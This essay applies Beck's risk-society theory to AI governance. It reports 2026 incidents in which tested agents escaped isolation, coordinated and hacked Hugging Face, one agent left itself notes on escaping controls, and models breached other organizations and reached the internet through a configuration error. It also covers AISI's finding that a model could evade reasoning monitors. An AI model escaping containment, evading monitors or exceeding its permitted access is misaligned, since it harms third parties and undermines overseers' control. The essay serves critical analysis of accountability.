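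Beck thought organized irresponsibility could arise without a conspiracy or anyone intending it, but that people exploit it. When a company can no longer deny a danger, he wrote, it tries to keep the damage diffuse and hard to attribute. *Legal responsibility in an entangled world* applies his term to global supply chains, in which national borders and time limits divide production into units that a court can examine only one at a time. It treats the lack of responsibility as a central reason for such chains rather than a by-product, though this falls short of a secret plan.

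Galantino traces the term "organized irresponsibility" to the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who used it in 1951 for large organizations in which people could no longer see who had power over them. Beck later applied it to global financial markets, where no single participant can change the overall flow or take the blame for it. Galantino extends it to politics. In February 2020, Italy's health minister said that scientists, not politicians, decided the measures against the coronavirus. Galantino argues that such statements move a political choice to experts, who cannot lose an election over it. But she also argues that politicians don't restore responsibility by overriding the experts and claiming every decision as their own, because they then treat the evidence about the consequences as one more opinion.

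She also shows that blaming someone can distract from the underlying problem. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people around L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted seven members of the national risk commission of manslaughter for their inadequate assessment. Six were eventually acquitted, and the seventh received a two-year sentence. Local administrators, who had done little about weak buildings, were not tried and received little public criticism. Giddens likewise expected that difficulty in assigning blame could lead to many lawsuits, since almost anyone might be held liable when responsibility is unclear.

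### Hugging Face

The break-ins of 2026 allow a more direct test, because one can ask in each case who knew, who disclosed it, who took the blame and who paid. Between July 9 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find information about the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

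Hugging Face knew of the intrusion first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until July 20. It then identified itself as the source and called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident", quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. In a longer account in August, it called the attack a warning shot.

Many officials took an interest. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). On August 4, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In September, members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, and Senator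 Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). On September 30, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16 for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported 27. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks, and no court has yet examined the allegations.

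Public nuisance is an old legal claim for interference with the rights of the public, such as polluting a river. It suits hazards that have many victims or many contributors. California cities and counties used it against former makers of lead paint, and did not have to prove which company's paint was on which wall. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Against OpenAI, the state seeks an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each loss of control counts as one violation, the maximum for 80 of them is $200,000 per defendant. If a court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, the maximum would be about $44 million per defendant. Penalties go to public authorities, so neither sum would compensate Hugging Face.

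In a statement quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Foreseeability matters legally because it counters the defense that nobody could have expected what the agents did. Blaming a culture may well be accurate, but it doesn't identify anyone who made a decision.

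### Anthropic and the Medicare portal

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had published harmful code that ran on 15 systems. Britain's AI Security Institute also had problems with agents in July. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Only Anthropic could have searched the records for break-ins at Australian government sites. Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at the company, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of them and found no break-ins.

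The committee was investigating OpenAI's other well-known incident. On June 18 an agent researching public health spending got into a non-public statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it saw no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The company learned of the intrusion in August. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on September 1, and the intrusion did not come up, though Altman himself may not have known about it by then. On September 10, twelve weeks after the intrusion, OpenAI sent the government a five-paragraph email, to an address that staff checked once a day. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia, adds that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to write parts of the email.

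Altman did not attend the Sydney hearing on October 6, as Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologized in his place. Asked why nobody had contacted ministers directly, Kwon said that staff had treated the incident as a technical problem and wanted to talk to their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*. His answer fits Beck's account of organized irresponsibility. Nobody needed to decide to keep the incident from the government, because each group handled its own part and none had the job of telling a minister. OpenAI has since changed its procedure, and Kwon said that it reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours.

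Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays in Canberra as well as at the company.

On October 12 the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review, including a new regulator and mandatory incident reporting. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the legislation is due next year and that, for now, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents.

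OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare break-in. The agent broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computer-crime laws generally require a person who knew the access was unauthorized, but an agent is not a person and the people at OpenAI did not know. The prime minister called the incident minor, which may be fair, but its size is not why the law did not apply.

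### Traceable, but not yet accountable

These cases count against Beck's claim that hazards are hard to trace to those responsible. His polluters could go unidentified among many others, but OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly what their agents had done, and legislators and attorneys general began asking questions within weeks. Hugging Face's investigators could also reconstruct thousands of separate actions from computer records, whereas no laboratory can tell which chimney a molecule of sulfur dioxide came from.

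These cases should not count for too much, for two reasons. First, we know only about incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so they are bound to make companies look forthcoming. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had made only about a third of its own cases public. Second, responsibility was easy to assign because the agents were running on the developer's behalf. If a criminal used an openly published model that a second company had modified and a third was hosting, the victim's situation would be much more like Beck's example of the river.

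Accountability is harder to judge because several inquiries are still open. So far the companies have faced embarrassment, legal costs and the expense of better safeguards, which may change their behavior more than a modest fine would. But the only consequence in the Medicare case has been a plan to legislate, which fits Beck's thesis rather well.

### The law on paying for AI harm

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Claims would still have depended on fault, but the directive would have helped victims prove it. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

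A revised Product Liability Directive remains, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. These rules provide much of what Beck asked for in 1991.

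But the directive has gaps where frontier AI is most unusual. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data that they do not use professionally, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it has not put on the market, and the main model in the July attack was an internal research model. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense protects manufacturers from liability for unsuspected side effects, the kind of hazard on which Beck built his theory.

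American law varies by state. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute closes much of Matthias's gap, although defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would go further. If a model did something that would make a human liable, and no user had intended or could have anticipated it, the developer would have to compensate injured bystanders, however careful it had been.

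Australia is considering a criminal offense of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. Britain has used this kind of offense against corporate bribery since 2010. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to find the executive who knew, and the burden of proving precautions falls on the company, which has the records. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that no one should be able to argue that they did not know "the computer was loaded". Such an offense seems better suited to the Medicare case than searching for a guilty employee. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which procedures are adequate, and at present the developers know most about that.

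None of these laws would do much about the largest dangers, because no developer could pay for the damage.

### "If we stop, others will go on"

An AI company that admits to creating a danger can also decline responsibility by saying that its withdrawal would change nothing, because its competitors would carry on. Suppose five developers together create a 5% risk of catastrophe. If one stops, the others hire its researchers and take over its customers, and the risk falls only to 4.8%. If all five stop, it falls to zero. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. Those reductions add up to 1 of the 5 points that the companies jointly create, so the other four-fifths of the risk is not attributed to any company.

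This is the same problem as the river with ten factories, where no single factory makes a difference. The Minnesota judges did not accept that a second fire excused the railroad, and it is hard to see why a second laboratory should excuse the first. Buddeberg discusses a similar case, the philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on exploitation in the global economy. Young observed that people who contribute to an injustice can plead that they didn't know, that they were working for somebody else, or that competition left them no choice. She concluded that liability for past harm is not enough, and that everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to change it.

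When everyone shares a responsibility, it is easy for nobody to feel responsible. Beck wrote of a division of labor in which everyone is both cause and effect "and thus non-cause". Buddeberg partly avoids this problem by making responsibility vary with a person's power to act. On that view, the head of a leading AI company has far more responsibility than a customer who pays for a chatbot.

The excuse may also be false. Besides adding one-fifth to the total, a leading developer shows competitors what is possible, and its products and spending put pressure on them to keep up, so its withdrawal might slow them considerably. Anthropic's stronger claim, that its presence reduces the danger, could well be true, but the companies can't all be more careful than their competitors.

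Beck noticed a related move by the nuclear industry. It no longer had to argue that reactors were safe, because it could make their risk look small by pointing to the dangers of other energy sources. An AI company can do the same by pointing to a less scrupulous rival or a developer in China.

If competition is a company's only reason to go on, it should want a rule that binds all its competitors equally, since such a rule would remove that reason. Companies that use this excuse do not always say so. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, and Amodei has called for the industry to coordinate its pace. Because reporting is a small burden and a binding limit on capabilities would be a large one, support for such a limit, in a form that a legislature could pass, would be much better evidence that a company means what it says.

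## Relations of definition: who says what counts as an AI risk

Whoever decides which safety procedures are adequate has considerable power over AI companies, and for now the companies mostly decide this themselves. Beck called such arrangements "relations of definition", meaning the rules and powers that determine what counts as a risk, what counts as proof, who must supply it and who pays.

Beck modeled the term "relations of definition" on Karl Marx's relations of production, such as the relation between a factory owner and the workers who have to sell him their labor. He calls both relations of domination. A chemical company has no power in Marx's sense over people who live beside its plant but work elsewhere. It still has power over them if the law lets its own chemists declare the fumes harmless and makes the neighbors prove otherwise.

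In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck writes that there is "no ontology of risk", meaning that risks do not exist apart from the conflict between those who take them and those exposed to them. Ewald said much the same about insurance. This is hard to accept literally, since plutonium would be dangerous even if nobody had called it a risk. But it is enough for Beck's purposes that definitions do determine which dangers a court, a ministry or a company acts on.

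He suggests studying relations of definition through four groups of questions:

1. Who determines how hazardous a product is: those who produce the hazard, those who benefit from it, or those exposed to it?
2. What knowledge of causes is involved, and who has a right to get which information from whom?
3. What counts as proof when all the knowledge is contested and probabilistic?
4. Who decides on compensation and precautions, and how far do the people most affected take part?

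With a pesticide, several parties share these powers. The manufacturer usually pays for the safety studies, but a government agency prescribes them and decides whether to approve the product, and any university can buy it and test it. With a frontier model, the developer does most of this itself, and nobody else can test the model before release unless the developer provides access.

### Naming the danger

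A company's power to define AI risk starts with choosing which dangers to list in its frontier safety framework. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has covered three kinds of ability since April 2025: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. An earlier version also covered persuasion, but OpenAI moved that to its ordinary usage policies. Even an extraordinary ability to change people's votes would therefore not put a model over any of the framework's thresholds.

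OpenAI also decided how bad a harm must be to count. The April 2025 version of its framework covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. California's legislators set much lower thresholds in a law that took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under the California law but would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds and revise them later.

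### How OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra

The classification of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, shows the rest of the process. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

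On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this conclusion the previous night from its own evaluations and expert assessments. It gathered more evidence over the following weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

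In assessments led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The first condition refers to "many" systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two, so the company seems to have resolved some doubt in favor of caution.

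In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. On a set of prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also added other layers of protection and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It released the model on September 3. Whether these safeguards were enough is a matter of judgment, and the same company named the danger, set the threshold, chose the tests, classified the model and approved the release.

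The classification had commercial disadvantages for OpenAI, so it was not simply self-serving. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it warned customers that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work. A company that only wanted to sell the model quickly could have read "many" more strictly to avoid the classification. The announcement also publicized how capable Astra was, but restricting the model's most impressive ability would be an odd choice if the aim were advertising.

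### What counts as proof

The biological tests show more clearly how much depends on choices about evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains that the High level applies to a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, so it tests whether Astra can troubleshoot experiments. Beck's second question is about causal assumptions like this one. If the main obstacle were getting materials, the tests would measure the wrong thing.

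OpenAI then has to set a threshold for each test. For one set of virology questions, it used a study in which 36 experts averaged 22.1%. It decided that 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, would indicate High capability. Astra scored about 56%. Another test, written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge. Its threshold is 80%, or 48 correct answers. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%) but refused to answer many questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses may well know the answer, and this raised Astra's score to 54 (90%), above the threshold.

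The rule seems sensible and works against the company's commercial interest. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. It also said that two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative and that it was considering retiring them.

The Critical level applies to a model that could help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen, or could complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI had used three tests of biological design for this level. It retired two and added three that it considers more informative and more relevant to the threat. Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of the resulting four tests, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. Replacing weak tests is reasonable, and OpenAI published the results of the old ones a final time. Still, a drug company could not normally change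 the main test of its product's safety and then judge the result alone.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In September 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The agreement between the two companies is mildly reassuring, but it should probably count for less than two fully independent opinions because both draw on the same small field of biosecurity specialists.

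### What outsiders could check

Outsiders supplied some of the materials for OpenAI's tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit, provided the virology questions, and 19 scientists with doctorates set the human baseline on another test. These contributions did not in themselves give outsiders the authority to decide what the results meant.

AISI examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning. Such monitoring works best if a model has to write its reasoning down. AISI estimated that, without writing anything down, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve ones that take people under 4 minutes. It concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

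AISI could not say whether Astra would do so. It had limited time and completed no monitoring tests in which the model worked through many steps as an agent, which is how that summer's break-ins happened. It also noted that the estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. In AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, OpenAI's system failed to supply up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning. AISI therefore made no claim about how well people can monitor Astra overall. OpenAI, to its credit, disclosed these limits in its system card, but Astra went on sale before the question was answered.

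Beck's second question also covers who has a right to information. A university has no general right to inspect a closed model or to test it with the safeguards switched off. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. In most other places, evaluators depend largely on the developer's consent. An evaluator who needs that consent for the next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one, even if nobody mentions it. Proposals to place evaluators inside the companies are meant to improve access.

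The fourth question is who decides on compensation and precautions. Courts, insurers and legislators decide on compensation after an accident, often without finding anyone who has to pay. The company decides before a release which precautions are sufficient. The people who would suffer from a cyberattack by Astra, such as a hospital's patients, had no formal role in deciding whether a 91.5% refusal rate was good enough.

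### The dispute over extinction

Some critics think companies gain this authority partly by talking about the end of the world. In *Frontier Panic*, Wakefield (2026) focuses on the category "frontier model", which she says became formal around 2023. In July 2023, an influential paper defined frontier AI by its potential danger to public safety, and four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Two months later, Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The term "frontier model" had meant only the most advanced systems, but now it also meant systems that needed special oversight. Wakefield argues that once people compare a model to an atomic bomb, only the laboratories and safety organizations seem qualified to govern it.

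Wakefield, a geographer, sees the same pattern in climate politics, where scientists proposed "planetary boundaries" that humanity should not cross. She thinks that in both cases an authority announces a catastrophe and secures its own position by holding the catastrophe back. She wants more freedom to experiment and fewer guardrails.

Bareis and colleagues share her suspicion but want more regulation of the harms that AI already causes. They argue that public attention is limited, so focusing on extinction leaves less of it for problems such as the market power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech in September 2023. They borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have instead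 of the real ones.

People who take the extinction risk seriously answer that many of those giving the warning have no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's models possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, is a university professor. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that some respected scientists warn of extinction. A claim can also be true even if it is useful to the person making it.

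This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger, but it doesn't answer the complaint about authority. Even if the danger is as grave as Anthropic and OpenAI believe, it doesn't follow that they should be the ones to define and measure it. If anything, a grave danger strengthens the case for having someone else check.

Companies may gain authority by warning of catastrophe, but they cannot always control what legislators do with the warnings. Bareis and colleagues cite a California bill, SB 1047, as a sign of the extinction narrative's influence. The Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, which would have made developers test their models and bear legal liability. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

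Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence about the public, not about legislators, whose time is more obviously limited. OpenAI's system card also reports tests on self-harm and on how Astra responds to teenagers with eating disorders, so OpenAI did not drop present harms in favor of future ones.

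The critics' point about testing is stronger. A developer can test whether a model explains how to culture a virus, but no test of a model would reveal that three companies dominate the market or that a police force is using a system unfairly. As long as testing models is the main way of finding AI risks, people will mostly find risks that lie in the model, whether or not anyone talks about extinction.

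### Denying a risk

Wakefield says a lot about the power people gain by announcing a danger but little about the power they gain by dismissing one. Beck calls the definition of risk a "power game", and this applies to both sides. He thought strong players could make risks look large for others and small for themselves. Rowland and Molina were right about CFCs. Their warning raised the standing of atmospheric chemists, and the manufacturers, who also had something to gain, disputed it for years.

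Beck developed this point in a quarrel with Luhmann in the 1980s. As Beck read him, Luhmann thought environmental protesters were the real source of trouble because their noise disturbed the smooth running of the economy, the law and science. Beck parodied this as "Schweigen entgiftet!", or "Silence decontaminates!" Wakefield comes close to the position Beck mocked when she calls panic that could smother experiment the real danger of AI. She accepts that some risks are real, such as a hack of the Pentagon, but her essay describes stories of models going rogue mainly as a way of creating fear. It appeared on July 30, 2026, the same day Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations.

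Governments can also deny or dismiss a risk. Bareis and colleagues list Vice President JD Vance among the politicians whose ties to technology investors helped move existential risk to the center of American policymaking. This seems mistaken, since Vance said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A government that sets no limit also decides what risk is acceptable, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want a limit.

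The same reasoning applies to test results. Outsiders have some reason to believe a company that classes its model as dangerous, because doing so brings costs, whereas the company saves money if it decides the model is not dangerous enough to need further safeguards. Outsiders should therefore first check OpenAI's finding that Astra was not Critical in biology and Anthropic's finding on CB-2, though both may well be correct. OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity is less in need of an independent check.

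### Sheep farmers and other experts

Brian Wynne raised a different objection to the accounts of Beck and Giddens. In both, laypeople mostly begin to doubt the experts after experts disagree in public, but Wynne thought that laypeople often have relevant knowledge of their own. In their introduction to Beck's 1992 book, he and Lash had earlier made the related complaint that technical experts get "pole position" in debates about risk, because risk assessment starts from the probability of physical harm.

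His evidence came from Cumbria, in northwest England, where rain brought down fallout from Chernobyl in May 1986. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area because they contained too much radioactive cesium. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks. Scientists had assumed that the cesium would soon bind to the soil, as it does in clay, but on the peaty uplands grass could still absorb it. The government extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012.

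Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had noticed several mistakes by officials and scientists. Some officials suggested feeding the sheep straw, which hill sheep hardly eat. Scientists spread a mineral on fenced plots to see whether it would reduce the cesium in sheep grazing there. The farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in enclosures, which would spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination was older and came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had burned in 1957. They had distrusted official reassurances for decades, and their distrust did not depend on scientists disagreeing with each other.

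Beck describes the individual in risk society as "blind to dangers" because the senses cannot detect them. The farmers could not detect cesium either, but they could see what was wrong with an experiment on sheep. As with the farm workers and the herbicides, the experts' error lay in an assumption about a place that other people knew better. (The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later objected to calling such farmers lay experts, since they were simply experts without certificates.)

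The closest equivalents for AI are probably the people who run the systems that models act on. In AISI's July tests, an open-source maintainer rejected the harmful code, and Hugging Face's staff noticed the break-in there before OpenAI did. Nurses, teachers and benefits clerks also see how colleagues use a model late on a Friday, which a developer's test is unlikely to reproduce. Laboratory technicians have the practical knowledge that OpenAI is trying to measure, but the biological assessment includes it mainly as questions and answers in a format that OpenAI chose.

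This comparison has limits. The Cumbrian farmers had spent their lives with sheep, but nobody has lived with an AI system that permanently escaped human control, so there may be no one with experience of that danger for the experts to overlook.

The damage from an AI-enabled cyberattack would depend on conditions in ordinary workplaces, and the people who work there can correct experts' assumptions. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers attacks on hardened systems. A hospital's IT staff may know that some of their scanners run on software that nobody has updated in ten years. A model well below the threshold could still be dangerous to that hospital.

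## Subpolitics: decisions that change society without a vote

Neither the patients of such a hospital nor their elected representatives had a vote on the release of Astra. Beck called this subpolitics, meaning decisions made outside the formal political system that reshape society. In *Risk Society*, the term mainly refers to firms, laboratories and professions, whose ordinary work changes how everyone lives. In his later books, it mostly refers to citizens who act directly, for example by boycotting a company, rather than through a party or parliament.

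### Between politics and business

Beck starts from a division between politics and business that he thinks industrial society took for granted. Citizens vote and debate, and the government may act only with their consent. The same people can invest, hire and sell as owners and managers without putting those decisions to a vote. The public accepted this because it expected new technology to make life better. "Progress replaces voting," Beck writes. If a machine put people out of work, governments, employers and unions argued about how to soften the "social consequences" but not about whether to have the machine.

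In Beck's view, this arrangement began to fail in the 1970s. Reactors, microelectronics and human genetics could change society more than most laws, and faith in progress was fading. Investment and research decisions had become too important to be private matters, yet the law still protected the freedom to invest and to do research. Beck therefore describes technical and economic development as a third category between politics and non-politics, where the scope of the changes "varies inversely with their legitimation".

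Beck's argument requires only that the approval a company needs does not grow in proportion to the consequences of what it does. The literal reading, that democratic backing shrinks as consequences grow, can't be right. It would mean that the smallest business decisions have the most democratic backing, but nobody votes on whether a bakery buys a new oven.

Governments also get involved late, because companies keep their plans secret from competitors and politicians tend to hear of a new technology once capital and jobs depend on it. Beck describes the resulting delay by quoting the political scientist Martin Jänicke, who says that today's problems come from yesterday's investments and the inventions of the day before, and that governments will respond tomorrow with measures that may start to work the day after.

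Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar complaint in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei blames the difference in speed between AI and politics. Beck would probably add that politicians have less time to react because companies tell them so late.

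### Medicine as the extreme case

Beck's most detailed example is in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in the womb. West German clinics registered just over 70 IVF births between 1978 and 1982. By early 1984, there were more than 600 IVF children, while expert commissions around the world were still writing their reports on whether IVF was wise.

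The technique raised questions well beyond treating infertility. A woman could now plan to have a child with an anonymous donor and no father in the household. Clinics could freeze embryos, and somebody would have to decide which embryos were healthy enough to implant. But critics could only speculate about the effects, because nobody could study them until doctors had used the technique. Beck compares this to a parliament that debates its laws after they have taken effect.

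Beck attributes doctors' power to how their profession is organized. It does its own research, trains its own members and runs the clinics where it applies the results. Even judges in malpractice cases have to rely on medical standards. A new treatment can become normal practice without any other body's approval, so the profession is in effect both legislature and government. This does not make individual doctors powerful. A hospital can dismiss a geneticist it employs, and the geneticist is probably thinking about the next result rather than the future of the family. Beck considers medicine an extreme case because most engineers work for companies whose managers decide what to do with their discoveries.

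A frontier AI company is closer to Beck's clinic than to his ordinary engineering firm. The same organization does the research, judges whether the result is safe, and can release it to millions of people within weeks. Unlike Beck's doctors, AI developers are not a licensed profession, and they answer to investors. The heads of AI companies also publish long essays about how they are changing society, whereas Beck's doctors hardly noticed that they were doing so.

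Parliaments did eventually regulate IVF. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended banning experiments on embryos more than 14 days after fertilization. Parliament made this law in 1990, and Germany passed a stricter act the same year. Politicians could therefore still control medicine, although the law came twelve years after the first IVF birth. That delay was manageable partly because human embryos developed at the same rate in 1990 as in 1978, whereas AI models change a great deal within a year.

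### Brent Spar

Beck's model for the second sense is the 1995 dispute over the Brent Spar, a disused floating oil store in the North Sea. Shell planned to sink it in the deep Atlantic, and the British government had approved the plan. Greenpeace activists occupied the structure. Drivers in several countries, above all Germany, began buying fuel elsewhere, and some German Shell stations reportedly lost up to half their sales. Germany's conservative chancellor, Helmut Kohl, sided with the protesters and raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major. Major defended the plan in the House of Commons on June 20, and Shell abandoned it the same day.

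For Beck, this was politics from below. People who had no vote on the matter, many of them in another country, overturned a decision that a company and an elected government had made together. (The 1986 book had already counted citizens' groups, courts and the press as subpolitics, so his later usage is more a change of emphasis than a new idea.)

Greenpeace had claimed that about 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board, but the true figure was roughly 100 tonnes, and Greenpeace apologized in September. The public had not elected Greenpeace and could not vote it out over the mistake, so subpolitics from below can have the same defect that Beck finds in companies. One company's retreat became a rule for all companies in 1998, when the governments around the northeast Atlantic agreed to ban the sinking of such installations, with a few exceptions.

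The boycott had advantages that a campaign against an AI company may lack. It concerned one visible object and one decision that Shell could easily reverse, and drivers could usually join in just by going to the next filling station.

### Promises, pauses and a shelved release

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The reason is a familiar one, that others would continue anyway.

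Anthropic's rules had left such changes to its board, which was to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members own no shares in the company, and the trust chooses most of the directors. The board or the trust might have objected, but no one else had the power to, because the company had made the promise only to itself. California's law on safety frameworks allows such revisions.

OpenAI's main decisions in the following months went the other way. On August 18, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.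 It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

The pause was a burden for OpenAI, which moved its research to more isolated systems and monitored far more of it. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also expects staff who receive a highest-priority alert to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

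On September 20, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert had the highest priority, staff took much longer than the August rules allowed. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and other work in which those models used tools.

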